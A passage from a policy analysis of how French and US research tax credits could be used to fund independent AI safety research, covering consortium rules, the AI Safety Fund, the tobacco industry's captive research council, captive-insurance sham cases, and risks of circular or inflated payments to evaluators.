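| Credit on an extra €1m paid to a public laboratory | Double count, until 2021 | Ordinary credit now | CICo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized company | €600,000 | €300,000 | €500,000 |
| Larger company with research spending below €100m | €600,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 |
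| Larger company with research spending above €100m | €100,000 | €50,000 | €400,000 |

The change therefore made support less generous for smaller companies but four times as generous, up to the cap, for the companies that spend the most on research. CMS's *Crédit d'impôt en faveur de la recherche collaborative*, a law firm's analysis, describes the credit as aimed mainly at start-ups and smaller companies, which fits the higher rate and the low cap but not the effect of the change.

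If a large AI developer pays a French university €10 million, only €6 million counts toward the credit, which is €2.4 million. That is 24 percent of the payment, compared with 14.55 percent in the first year for the $10 million payment in the United States. The French credit has no base amount, so it doesn't shrink in later years.

#### Conditions on the laboratory and the contract

French law offers the higher rate but sets conditions that section 41(e) lacks. The research organisation must have approval from the research ministry. The Assemblée nationale amendment that proposed the credit also requires it to meet a European Commission definition, which CMS summarises as an organisation, such as a university or research institute, whose main aim is to do research independently or to spread the results widely.

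The company and the laboratory can't be related. French tax law treats them as related if one owns most of the other or makes its decisions in practice, or if the same third party controls both. So a developer couldn't create its own safety institute, keep control of it and claim CICo for what the institute charged. The test of control in practice is useful because it can cover a nonprofit, which has no shares for the developer to own.

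The contract must also meet several conditions:

- The parties sign it before the joint research begins.
- The laboratory charges no more than its costs, as Leyton (2023) notes in a review of the rules.
- The laboratory's charges make up at most 90 percent of the project's total cost.
- The parties agree on a common aim and on how to share the work, risks and results.
- The laboratory may publish the results of its own research, and the company can't take all the rights in the project's results.

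Under the 90 percent limit, the company can't pay someone else to do the whole project. If a laboratory charges €10 million, the project must cost at least €11.11 million, so the company or another partner must contribute at least €1.11 million. A developer could contribute by assigning some of its researchers to the project. Free access to its models would be harder to value and couldn't earn the credit directly, because CICo covers only what the laboratory charges.

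The at-cost rule stops a laboratory from raising its price to capture part of the subsidy. It also prevents the laboratory from building a surplus, which could leave it more dependent on the next contract. An independent evaluator might reasonably want to earn a margin and save it, so that it could keep operating if it lost a client.

The publication rule would be the most valuable one for an American credit to copy. It protects the laboratory's own findings without requiring the company to publish all its secrets. A US version would need to specify whether the company could delay publication to fix a dangerous flaw, and for how long.

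#### Fit with AI safety

CICo covers more kinds of work than the American basic research credit. Entreprendre.Service-Public.fr's *Crédit d'impôt en faveur de la recherche collaborative (CICo)* (2023), a French government guide, describes the credit as covering applied research with an objective the company sets in advance, as well as experimental development using prototypes. An interpretability project could therefore aim openly at improving the developer's next model, without any dispute over whether that objective was too commercial.

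The credit suits independent evaluation less well. A laboratory designing a new safety method with a developer can share the aims, risks and results, but an evaluator judging whether the developer's safeguards work should keep more distance. European rules distinguish collaboration from research that a client commissions, so a standard evaluation contract probably belongs under the ordinary French credit. Making an evaluator share in a product's success just to earn a higher rate would be a mistake.

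France has made it easier for research organisations that also sell services to take part in its Collaborative Tax Credit. *BOFiP clarifies the definition of ORDC for the Collaborative Tax Credit (CICo)*, a summary by the consultancy GAC Group, reports that the tax authority originally expected these organisations' activities to be mostly non-commercial but relaxed that expectation in March 2025. The change would matter to a nonprofit that funded its research partly through contract work, as Epoch AI does in the United States.

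CICo originally applied to contracts signed by the end of 2025. According to GAC Group's *CICo 2026*, Parliament extended it to December 31, 2028, through Article 37 of the 2026 finance law, and the tax authority updated its guidance on April 1, 2026. The extension helps laboratories plan, but the law came only in February 2026, so a company negotiating a contract that January couldn't have been sure that the credit would still exist.

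### Whether the French incentives increased research

It is unclear how much the double count increased payments to public laboratories. Comparing payments before and after 2022 would be misleading because CICo began when the double count ended, so some contracts may have moved from one credit to the other.

Comparing companies on either side of the €100 million threshold would be much more informative than looking at the national total. For larger companies below the threshold, the credit on a new contract fell from 60 percent to 40 percent if the contract qualified for CICo, while for companies above it, the credit rose from 10 percent to 40 percent, up to the cap. If these incentives affected payments, those from the biggest research spenders should have grown faster after 2022 than those from companies just below the threshold. Researchers would have to allow for other differences between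 the two groups.

They would also need to measure the amount of research done as well as payments to universities. A company can close a project in its own laboratory and pay a university to do the same work, which raises payments without adding any research. That would be disappointing for ordinary product research, but it could still have some value for AI safety if the university was freer than the developer's own staff to publish what it found.

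## Several developers paying into one research body

A university laboratory with a single $10 million agreement may depend heavily on the developer that pays for it. If several developers fund one research body, each supplies only part of the money. For payments like these, Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code has a general rule that is only slightly more generous than the rule for hiring an evaluation company, and a rule for energy research that is much more generous.

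### The two consortium rules

In 1996 Congress let companies count 75 percent of what they pay a research consortium, instead of the usual 65 percent. If the developer pays its $10 million to a consortium for qualified research, $7.5 million counts toward its main credit. The credit is $1.05 million in the first year, of which the developer keeps $525,000 after the usual reductions. In the long run, it keeps $70,000 more than if it paid an evaluation company, which is a weak reason to set up a joint laboratory.

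In 2005 Congress added a separate credit for energy research consortia, worth 20 percent of the whole payment with no base amount. If Congress copied it for AI safety, the $10 million payment would earn a $2 million credit, and the developer would lose none of that in later years. Guenther says the energy credit covers only a portion of each payment, usually 65 percent, but the Internal Revenue Code contains no such reduction.

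| | General research consortium | Energy research consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Tax-exempt charity or business association | Tax-exempt charity, or another body that does energy research in the public interest |
| Main activity | Conducting scientific research | Conducting energy research |
| Private foundations | Excluded | Excluded |
| Payers | The company and at least one unrelated taxpayer | At least five unrelated payers in the calendar year |
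| Largest payer | No limit | At most 50 percent of the year's money for energy research |
| Contributions | Count only if the research is on the company's behalf | Count |
| First-year credit on $10m | $1.05m | $2m |
| Lasting gain | $0.525m | $2m |

Both rules exclude research done abroad, and a company can't count the same dollars under both.

The tax rules for contributions affect the research body's independence. Under the general rule, the developer needs a right to the results, as it does with any contractor. The energy rule doesn't require the research to be done on the payer's behalf, so a company can apparently contribute without claiming any rights to the results. Energy research must still be qualified research, which has to aim at a new or improved product or process of the taxpayer's own. An AI credit with the same definition could cover a shared project on detecting deception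 in models, because every payer could use the findings. It would exclude research on liability law, and probably an assessment meant only to inform the public.

A flat credit also pays for research that developers would have supported anyway. If a developer would have given $8 million without the credit and gives $10 million with it, the government spends $2 million to get $2 million of additional research. If the developer would have given $9 million, the government spends $2 million to get $1 million.

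### Why energy research got special treatment

The energy credit came from the Senate's version of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The House version had no such provision. Arkin, reviewing that year's changes to the research credit, places the energy credit among tax measures meant to promote energy production and conservation. Lawmakers gave hydrogen fuel cell vehicles and more efficient lighting as examples of research that could qualify. They don't seem to have explained why they chose five payers or a 50 percent limit, so those numbers are a weak guide for AI.

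The same act let companies count 100 percent of what they pay for energy research by three kinds of outside researcher:

- universities and colleges;
- federal laboratories;
- businesses that averaged 500 or fewer employees in either of the two previous calendar years, if the payer owns less than half of the business.

These payments go into the main credit, so a similar rate for AI safety would give a developer the same credit for an outside payment as for its own researchers' wages. Many commercial evaluators are probably small enough to qualify. But a developer could own 49 percent of an evaluator and still count the whole fee, so the ownership limit would be a poor test of independence. The 100 percent rate would help universities mainly with applied projects, because a developer founded after 1983 already gets more from the basic research credit.

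The consortium credit seems to have had little effect. Guenther found that companies made little use of it or of the basic research credit. This finding doesn't show how much the consortium credit matters to the few research bodies that could benefit from it.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) looks like the kind of body Congress had in mind. EPRI (2024) describes itself as an independent nonprofit, founded in 1972, that brings member organisations together with its own scientists and engineers for public-interest energy and environmental research. Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its members claim the credit.

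EPRI also spends federal money, which its *Independent Auditor's Report* lists in a separate schedule. The 50 percent limit may not apply to a government. It applies to any "single person", while the rule on funded research refers to "another person (or governmental entity)". The difference suggests that a government isn't a person for this purpose, so an AI research body could probably get most of its money from a federal agency without its other payers losing the credit. That would make sense, since the limit is there to stop one private payer from dominating.

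### What utilities could count

Electric and other utilities were claiming the research credit for their dues to industry research bodies before Congress created either consortium rule. The IRS set out its position in *Membership Payments Made to Industry-Created Research Organizations*, settlement guidelines from about 1995. These bodies were nonprofits that did little or no research themselves. They collected dues, planned a research programme and hired outside firms to carry it out. They also published the results and ran workshops, and some took part in litigation.

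The utilities wanted to count all their dues to the nonprofits toward the tax credit. The IRS allowed only the part that paid for qualified research, and counted 65 percent of that. It excluded spending on literature reviews, training sessions, market surveys, research abroad and the nonprofits' own administration.

The utilities objected that this cut their overhead twice, because the 65 percent rule already removes 35 percent for overhead. The IRS replied that the 35 percent represented the overhead of the firms doing the experiments, and that the nonprofit in the middle had a second layer of overhead that didn't qualify. This was the IRS's negotiating position, not a court decision, but it is persuasive, because a company that ran its own programme of outside contracts couldn't count its general administration either.

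Suppose a developer pays $10 million in dues to a similar body for AI safety. The body spends $7 million on qualifying experiments by outside laboratories, $1 million on workshops and $2 million on running the programme:

| Rule | Amount that counts | First-year credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 65 percent rule | $4.55m | $0.637m |
| General consortium rule, if it applies | $5.25m | $0.735m |
| Flat 20 percent credit, if it applies | $7m | $1.4m |

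The developer would get $0.91 million if it spent the whole sum on hiring the laboratories directly. The 75 percent rate would match that only if the shared body spent about 87 percent of its dues on qualifying work (65 ÷ 75). A consortium with its own laboratory could do better, because its research overhead would count as part of the price of the research, as a contractor's does.

The utilities' research bodies made their results available to the public, usually for a small fee, and the IRS didn't treat that as a reason to refuse the credit. A shared body for AI safety could likewise publish its work without the developers who fund it losing the credit.

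### The AI Safety Fund

The closest existing arrangement among AI developers is the AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), it is a $12 million initiative. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic funders (Schmidt Sciences, the McGovern and Packard foundations, and Jaan Tallinn) paid for it. The report doesn't break down the total by funder.

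The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second, in November 2025. At most $2.8 million remains, before any running costs, and the Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects aimed at urgent problems. This is a small pool for an industry whose leading companies earn billions of dollars. METR alone raised commitments of about six times as much in six months of 2026.

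SecureBio used one of the grants to build a 322-question test of whether models can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. Developers, regulators and academic researchers can all use it. A single developer might not have paid for a test that would help its rivals just as much, which is the usual economic argument for subsidising shared research.

But the fund only chooses research projects and pays others to carry them out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 second-round grantees, selected from over 100 proposals. Only four are universities, and the rest are nonprofits and companies, so the fund couldn't rely on the separate rule for bodies that pass money on to universities.

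Both consortium rules require a body that operates primarily "to conduct" research. For organisations that make grants to universities, the Code instead uses the phrase "to promote scientific research", which suggests that making grants isn't conducting research. One could argue against this reading that the utilities' research bodies planned whole programmes and hired firms to carry them out, and that the rules would exclude some of the industry's most obvious candidates if this didn't count as conducting research. That argument might help a body that designs and directs the experiments, but it is weak for a fund that chooses among other people's proposals.

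The Forum itself would also fail the test. It is a business association, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three purposes: developing safety practices and standards, advancing the science, and helping companies and governments share information. Of these, only advancing the science is research. The Forum's tax status would be acceptable under the general consortium rule, but the energy rule would require it to qualify as a body that conducts research in the public interest.

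A developer that gave the AI Safety Fund $10 million today would therefore probably get no research credit. The 65 percent rule wouldn't help unless the grantees were working on the developer's behalf. Even then, some projects might not qualify, such as the University of Toronto's, which is presumably being done in Canada. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund supported only research on models that companies had already deployed. The credit excludes research on products already in commercial production, so a developer would have to show that the work was meant to improve a later model or a new safeguard.

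Congress could solve the main problem by letting a consortium conduct research itself or pay unrelated organisations to do it. Congress would then need to decide how much the consortium could spend on administration, and whether that spending should earn a credit.

### When one developer gives too much

If one payer exceeds the energy rule's 50 percent limit, the research body isn't an energy research consortium that year, and every payer loses the flat credit.

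Suppose Congress copied this rule for AI safety, and five unrelated developers paid $100 million into a joint laboratory, with one giving $60 million and the others $10 million each. The largest payer would lose a credit of $12 million, and the others would lose $2 million each, even though they have no control over what the largest payer gives. If they have rights in the results and meet the other conditions, they could use the general consortium rule instead, which has no limit on the largest payer. Each $10 million payment would then earn a credit of $1.05 million in the first year.

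The largest payer could restore the flat credit by cutting its payment to $40 million, which would be exactly half of an $80 million total and so allowed under the rule. The five developers would then receive $16 million of credits between them, but the laboratory would have $20 million less to spend. Alternatively, the other developers could raise their payments by a total of $20 million.

A pool that meets the limit can still break it if one developer withdraws. If one developer planned to pay $40 million and four others $10 million each, one of the smaller developers could cancel in December and leave the laboratory with only four payers, one of which had supplied 57 percent of the money. Those four would lose $14 million of credits. This would give the smallest payers considerable power over the others, so the developers would want binding commitments early in the year.

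A better rule would limit the credit without disqualifying everyone. It could count the largest payer's money only up to the total the others gave. In the first example, the largest payer would earn a credit on $40 million of its $60 million, and the others would earn a credit on everything they gave. The government would still pay $16 million, and the laboratory would keep all $100 million.

The five-payer test, by contrast, is too easy to meet because the energy rule sets no minimum payment. One developer could give $50 million, a second $49.7 million and three others $100,000 each. The body would pass both tests even though two companies supplied 99.7 percent of its money. A minimum share for each of the five, such as 5 percent, would prevent this.

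### Finding five unrelated payers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They would probably count as unrelated under both consortium rules, which treat companies as related only if section 52 of the Code treats them as a single employer. That broadly requires common ownership of more than 50 percent.

That test does not account for large minority stakes. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 percent of an AI developer and sells the developer most of the computing it uses. The cloud company profits when the developer's models sell well and loses money if a worrying safety finding delays them. The two companies would count as separate payers, so each could give $40 million to a $100 million pool without breaching the 50 percent limit, although together they would supply 80 percent of the money.

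This is a realistic possibility, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If any sizeable investment made two companies related, the Forum's six members would include at most four unrelated payers, or three if Amazon and Google also counted as related to each other through Anthropic.

A stricter test could therefore make it hard to find five unrelated frontier developers. Congress could reduce the number to three, or rely on other payers to reach five. The energy rule doesn't require every payer to be a company or to claim a credit, so the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic supporters could count toward the five. Insurers and large business customers could also join, and they would have stronger reasons than the developers to want to learn about problems early.

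Philanthropic money isn't always separate from the industry either. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of money from Coefficient Giving depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. A donor whose wealth consists of AI shares has a financial interest in the industry's success, but a relatedness test for companies wouldn't detect it. Excluding every such donor would be impractical. Requiring the research body to publish its payers' large holdings in AI companies would be easier and would at least let readers judge for themselves.

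### How far pooling protects researchers

Pooled funding makes it harder for one developer to punish a research body. If five developers each pay a fifth of its budget and one leaves over an unwelcome finding, the body loses 20 percent of its income, whereas an evaluator with only one client would lose all of it. Developers may also find it harder to ask for favours when their rivals can see the requests. A body that compares several companies' models might get support from the companies whose models did well.

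This protection is much weaker when the payers want the same thing. The tobacco companies, for example, were rivals when they paid for a joint research council. AI developers also compete with one another, but all of them might dislike research showing that models like theirs are unsafe to release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. This shows that rival payers don't always have opposing interests, although it is a legitimate use of an industry body and doesn't show that the developers would suppress safety research together.

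How the fund chooses grantees may therefore matter more than how many companies pay into it. At first, the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the AI Safety Fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Each of the Forum's six member companies has one representative on its board, and four of those representatives have titles in policy or public affairs. The Forum describes the second round's selection process as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers. Nobody has shown that the change in management affected which projects won grants. But the fund's result under the five-payer and 50 percent tests would have been the same before and after it lost its independent manager.

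The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project puts a government body in charge instead. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported that OpenAI had committed about £5.6 million and that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were also supporting the project. A government doesn't need the developers' approval to survive, though it can have its own reasons to favour the industry. A US credit modelled on the energy rule would do little for this kind of pool, because it would exclude research done abroad and probably also bodies that only make grants.

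Pooled funding can also be slow. The AI Safety Fund's second call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, and the grants came ten months later. Meridian's closure may explain part of the delay. A ten-month wait is acceptable for a new testing method that researchers will use for years, but far too long for an evaluation that a developer needs before it releases a model. For such urgent work, a developer will usually have to hire the evaluator directly.

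## Captive research bodies and circular payments

Rival companies can jointly control a research body as firmly as one company can alone. The largest American cigarette makers jointly controlled the Council for Tobacco Research, which paid scientists for real research, for more than 40 years. In a different kind of abuse, some business owners take tax deductions for premiums they pay to small insurance companies they own. In the worst cases, the money returns to the owners and buys almost no insurance. A tax credit for AI developers' outside payments would be open to both abuses, and the tobacco companies' payments would probably have passed the tests that courts use against the insurance schemes.

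### The Council for Tobacco Research

By late 1953, at least five published studies of smokers had linked smoking to lung cancer. The next year, the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could fund sceptics and keep a controversy alive. In newspaper advertisements in January 1954, the companies promised smokers impartial research and said they would publish the results.

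The council had a scientific director and a scientific advisory board, as a respectable funder would, but it also funded Special Projects separately. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, an entry in a wiki about corporate influence, describes these as research that was connected with lawsuits and preparing witnesses, and that the council funded without peer review. The top lawyers of six companies oversaw the projects: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard, Liggett, Brown & Williamson and American Tobacco.

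The US government sued the tobacco industry for racketeering in 1999, and much of the detail comes from the government's side of the case. The Justice Department's proposed findings (2003) argue that each company approved projects its lawyers had recommended. Another part of the government's case, *The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*, describes a 1965 letter in which a Yale medical professor asked the council's lawyer for money to study data suggesting that cancer was no worse in smokers than in nonsmokers.

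The companies replied that they had kept their 1954 promises throughout the council's existence. The courts mostly sided with the government. In a dispute over 305 documents about the Special Projects, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997) repeated an earlier finding that the projects served "the economic interests of the tobacco industry". In the main judgment, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Kessler (2006) treated the Special Projects, the recruitment of witnesses and several special accounts run by lawyers as joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed. In a passage that Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reproduces, she wrote that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". She also found that the companies had "suppressed research", as Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*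 reported, though she thought the government had failed to prove that they deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market.

By then the council no longer existed. A 1998 settlement had required the industry to dissolve it and two related bodies, and Kessler's ruling barred the companies from re-creating them in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. An appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*.

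#### Why counting the payers would not have helped

When the committee changed its name in March 1964, a press release promised that independent doctors and scientists would set its research policy. According to the government's case, five companies were behind that release, all competing for the same smokers. Lawyers for a sixth company, Liggett, later helped oversee the Special Projects. The renamed council would have met the energy credit's five-payer test, and it would also have met the 50 percent test if no company paid more than half.

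Competition among the tobacco companies didn't protect the research, because they all feared the same findings. Proof that cigarettes cause cancer would hurt all of them in court and reduce their sales.

A similar body might even qualify for today's basic research credit. Section 41, as published on GovInfo, lets a business association that funds university research qualify without an independent board. A study of how cancer develops could formally count as having no specific commercial objective, even if the payers' lawyers had picked it for its usefulness at trial.

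The ordinary rules would do slightly better, because contract research has to aim at a new or improved product, and a study meant to help win a lawsuit doesn't. But the IRS would have to discover the study's purpose. Much of what the public knows about the tobacco companies' motives comes from internal documents revealed by whistleblowers and decades of lawsuits. An auditor looking at an invoice for cell biology would have had little reason to suspect anything.

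### How courts recognise a sham payment

A captive insurance company is one that insures its own owners' businesses. Many captives are legitimate, and large companies use them to cover risks that ordinary insurers price badly. The tax advantage comes from two rules. A business can deduct insurance premiums but not money it sets aside for future losses, and a small insurer can choose to pay tax only on its investment income, so the premiums it receives are tax-free. Congress set the limit for this treatment at $1.2 million of premiums a year and raised it to $2.2 million in the mid-2010s. An owner who controls both businesses can therefore deduct up to that amount each year in one and receive it tax-free in the other.

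An eye surgeon in Texas did this with two captives. Judge Jones's November 2025 US Tax Court opinion on the penalties, in *Patel v. Commissioner*, describes what revealed the scheme.

The captive insurers joined a pool that was supposed to share risks among many businesses. Participants paid 51 percent of their premiums into the pool and got much of that money back in less than a year.

**The customer set the price.** An actuary was supposed to base the premiums on the risks but changed them on request. The surgeon's assistant once asked by email "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". The surgeon's businesses paid the captives just over $4.5 million in the years at issue, or about $1.1 million a year. They also kept their ordinary commercial insurance, which covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year.

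**The captives took on little risk.** In an earlier decision in the same case, the court had held that the captives didn't spread risk and so weren't providing insurance. The surgeon said a malpractice incident was one reason he set up a captive, but he never insured his malpractice risk with either one.

Jones found *Malone & Hyde* (1995) the closest of the older cases. A company paid premiums to an unrelated insurer, which passed part of the premiums and part of the risk to the company's own subsidiary in Bermuda. The subsidiary had only $120,000 of capital, and the company promised to cover the insurer's losses if the subsidiary couldn't pay, so the company kept the risk it claimed to insure. The appeals court called the subsidiary essentially a sham and refused the deduction, even though the company had paid the premiums to an independent insurer.

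#### The economic substance doctrine

Since the 1930s, courts have been able to ignore a transaction that follows the letter of the tax code but does nothing except save tax. Congress wrote this doctrine into the code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must pass both parts of a test:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax.
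- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

In *Patel*, the Tax Court decided for the first time when this version of the doctrine applies. It held that a judge must first ask whether the doctrine is relevant to the kind of transaction at issue, and found that it was, because courts had long applied it to insurance. The captives then failed both parts of the test.

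The surgeon and his wife argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to arrangements that Congress had deliberately encouraged. They cited decisions in which taxpayers had kept the tax benefits of investing in solar water heaters and cleaner coal, although those investments made little sense before tax. Jones answered that Congress had never encouraged anyone to deduct premiums for insurance that wasn't insurance. An AI developer would make the couple's argument about a research credit with more force, because the credit is supposed to get companies to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. By Jones's logic, a developer could safely claim the credit for an evaluation that it would never have bought without it, but not for one that nobody carried out.

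The council's payments would have easily passed the doctrine's test. The companies parted with their money, scientists did the work, and the companies had a substantial purpose apart from tax, which was to defend themselves in court and reassure smokers. The doctrine is aimed at payments with no purpose except tax, so a strong desire to influence the findings helps the payer pass.

#### Penalties and the chance of an audit

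A company that fails the test loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20 percent of the tax it underpaid, or 40 percent if it didn't disclose the relevant facts with its tax return. Telling auditors later doesn't avoid the higher rate, and showing good faith doesn't avoid the penalty, as National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) explains. The court approved the 40 percent rate for two of the surgeon's tax years.

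It used the rate again in March 2026, penalising a married couple whose business paid premiums to a captive the husband owned, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Tax Court Upholds Tax Penalties Against Taxpayer’s Insurance Scheme* (2026). In May it applied the rate to an owner of a metal-coating business, as Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reported. ThinkAdvisor (2026) noted that the business's returns hadn't disclosed its connection with its insurer.

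The 40 percent penalty is a weak deterrent by itself. If the IRS catches the developer wrongly claiming a $0.91 million credit, the developer repays the credit and owes another $0.364 million. Counting only the credit and the penalty, a false claim is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 71 percent (1 ÷ 1.4). Interest, lawyers' fees and embarrassment lower that threshold, but probably not to the IRS's actual detection rate.

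That rate may also be falling. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IRS lost about 27 percent of its workforce in 2025, including 26 percent of the agents who conduct audits. Of the roughly 260 engineers who help examine large businesses, 120 reportedly lost their jobs. Roberson and colleagues, who work at KPMG, haven't seen a meaningful fall in the number of examinations, and the research credit is still a priority. But they meet more junior engineers who know little about the industry they are examining. Few such engineers could judge whether a $10 million study of deception in language models was worth the price.

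From the 2026 tax year, most companies must report their research spending separately for each product or process. This will help the IRS check what the research was for, but it won't show who appoints an outside laboratory's board or who buys computing from whom.

### Moving a safety team into a nonprofit

Suppose a developer already spends $10 million a year on a safety team, $8.5 million of it on qualifying wages and the rest on overhead. If it moves the whole team into a new organisation and pays that organisation $10 million a year to continue the same work, the credit depends mainly on whether the new organisation has an owner.

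If the organisation is a company and the developer owns more than half of it, section 41(f)(1) treats the two as a single taxpayer, and Treasury Regulation 1.41-6 generally disregards payments between them. So the developer can't count its fee as a contract research expense, but the group can still count the team's wages, as it did before the move. The rule also stops a group from inflating its claim by having one member charge another more than the work cost.

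Section 41(f)(1) covers businesses "under common control", whether or not they are corporations, but the Treasury's tests for control measure ownership of shares, profits or capital. A nonprofit laboratory has no shares, and a developer that chooses all its directors does not own its profits or capital, so the laboratory probably counts as a separate taxpayer.

The table compares the first-year credit under present law with the credit if Congress added a flat 20 percent credit for outside payments and kept the group rule. It treats the $10 million as extra spending, as in the running example.

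| New home of the safety team | Present law | With a flat 20 percent outside credit |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary, 60 percent owned by the developer | $1.19m | $1.19m |
| Company, 45 percent owned by the developer | $0.91m | $2m |
| Nonprofit whose directors the developer appoints | $0.91m | $2m |

Present law catches the subsidiary but not the other two. This does little harm, because the 65 percent rule gives the developer a smaller credit for hiring a captive nonprofit than for employing the team directly. That protection is accidental, and a generous outside credit would remove it. In the long run, the developer in the example would collect $2 million a year instead of about $0.6 million for the same research by the same people.

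#### What the private foundation bar adds

The basic research and consortium rules offer some protection by barring private foundations, which would usually exclude a charity that got nearly all its money from one developer. Under Treasury regulations, a body that does research only for the businesses that created it also can't qualify as a scientific charity. A newly separated safety team that worked only for its old employer would fail both tests.

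The bar has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to ordinary contract research, so the developer could still count 65 percent of a fee. It also depends on where the money comes from, not who makes the decisions. Broadly, a charity avoids private foundation status if about a third of its support comes from the government or a wide range of donors. The developer could supply the other two thirds, appoint the directors and choose the research, yet an independent institute funded by one philanthropist's endowment would be excluded.

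A better test would be whether one organisation has power over the other's decisions. The French collaborative credit already treats two organisations as related if one makes the other's decisions in practice. American pension rules are more precise. They generally treat a tax-exempt organisation as under common control with another organisation if at least 80 percent of one's directors represent the other or can be replaced by it. Congress could adopt this test for an AI credit, but the 80 percent threshold would be much too high, because a developer that appoints six of ten directors can already outvote the rest.

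Even a good test of who controls the board would miss other forms of control. A developer might appoint no board members and still decide whom the laboratory may assign to a project, which models it can access and whether it can pay its staff next year. Developers usually have a legitimate reason for holding these powers, such as protecting trade secrets. A rule that treated all of them as control would disqualify most of the serious evaluators now working with developers.

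### A grant that returns as computing purchases

AI developers sell access to models, which every AI safety laboratory needs, so money they pay a laboratory can easily come back to them. For example, a developer might pay a laboratory $10 million under a research contract that requires the laboratory to spend $8 million of it on access to the developer's models. Supplying that access might cost the developer $3 million.

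The developer's true cost is $5 million, made up of the $2 million that the laboratory keeps and the $3 million cost of running the models. Income tax largely reflects this, because the $8 million that the developer gets back is taxable revenue. The developer deducts $10 million and $3 million and adds $8 million to its income, for a net deduction of $5 million. The research credit does not subtract the returned money, so the whole $10 million earns a first-year credit of $0.91 million, of which $0.728 million comes from the returned $8 million. With a flat 20 percent credit, the developer would receive $2 million, or 40 percent of its true cost.

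Whether present law prevents this depends on how much of the access the laboratory uses. If it uses none, the payment closely resembles the premiums in *Patel*, and a court would probably treat the $8 million as if the developer had never paid it. If it uses all of the access for real experiments, the developer has a strong defence. The precedents on circular payments mostly concern related companies, while this laboratory may be unrelated to the developer and may have received exactly what it needed. An honest laboratory might well have bought the same access even if the contract had not required it.

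Congress has already dealt with one circular arrangement in section 41. A company can count rent for computers used in its own research, but it must subtract any rent it receives for substantially identical equipment. Without that rule, two companies could rent each other the same machines and both claim a credit. The rule doesn't cover contract research or basic research payments.

A separate tax on self-dealing would apply in some cases. It generally covers a private foundation's purchases of goods or services from a major donor, even at a fair price. It doesn't cover a laboratory that isn't a private foundation and buys from the developer that funds it.

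The simplest remedy would be to reduce the amount that earns the credit by whatever the recipient spends with the payer. In the example, only $2 million would count. That is too strict, since the developer also bore $3 million of computing costs, but it avoids disputes over the size of those costs. The rule would need to cover purchases from companies that resell the developer's models, and from a cloud company with a large stake in the developer. Otherwise the money could return to the developer through another company, as the premiums did in *Malone & Hyde*.

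### An inflated fee

A developer that overpays an independent evaluator to increase its tax credit loses money unless it gets most of the excess back. If the work is worth $4 million and the developer pays $10 million, the extra $6 million raises the first-year credit by only $0.546 million. Even a 20 percent credit would return only $1.2 million of the excess.

It could do so without any suspicious transfer. Many evaluators sell other services, such as protecting a company's systems from hackers. Suppose the real prices are $6 million for an evaluation that qualifies for the credit and $4 million for security work that doesn't. The evaluator and developer instead agree to put $9 million and $1 million on the invoice. The total is still $10 million, so the evaluator loses nothing, and the developer's first-year credit rises by $273,000. Under a flat 20 percent credit, it would rise by $600,000.

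The law plainly forbids this, since only money paid for research counts, but it is hard to prove. In *Patel*, the court could compare the captives' premiums with what commercial insurers charged the same businesses. No comparable market exists for evaluations of advanced AI models. Each evaluation is different, developers rarely disclose what they pay, and a high fee may reflect a shortage of people who can do the work. The IRS would probably catch a price ten times too high, but not one 50% too high.

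Requiring a separate contract for credited work would help a little. A cap based on the evaluator's own costs, like the one in France's collaborative credit, would help more, because wages and computing bills are easier to verify than the value of a finding. The cap would also limit the profits of honest evaluators.

### Renewal that depends on favourable findings

Present law doesn't address the pressure on an evaluator to please a developer in order to be rehired. A developer can pay an unrelated evaluator a fair price for competent work, with a fee that doesn't depend on the results and none of the money returning to the developer. Both sides still understand that the evaluator won't be hired again next year if its reports cause trouble. The whole fee qualifies as a payment for contract research, and the economic substance doctrine doesn't help because the developer has bought a real evaluation.

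A rule against bonuses for good results would not change this unwritten understanding, and disclosure would help only partly. Disclosure would have ended the secrecy over FrontierMath, but readers can't tell from a published fee what the evaluator feared would happen if it reported bad news.
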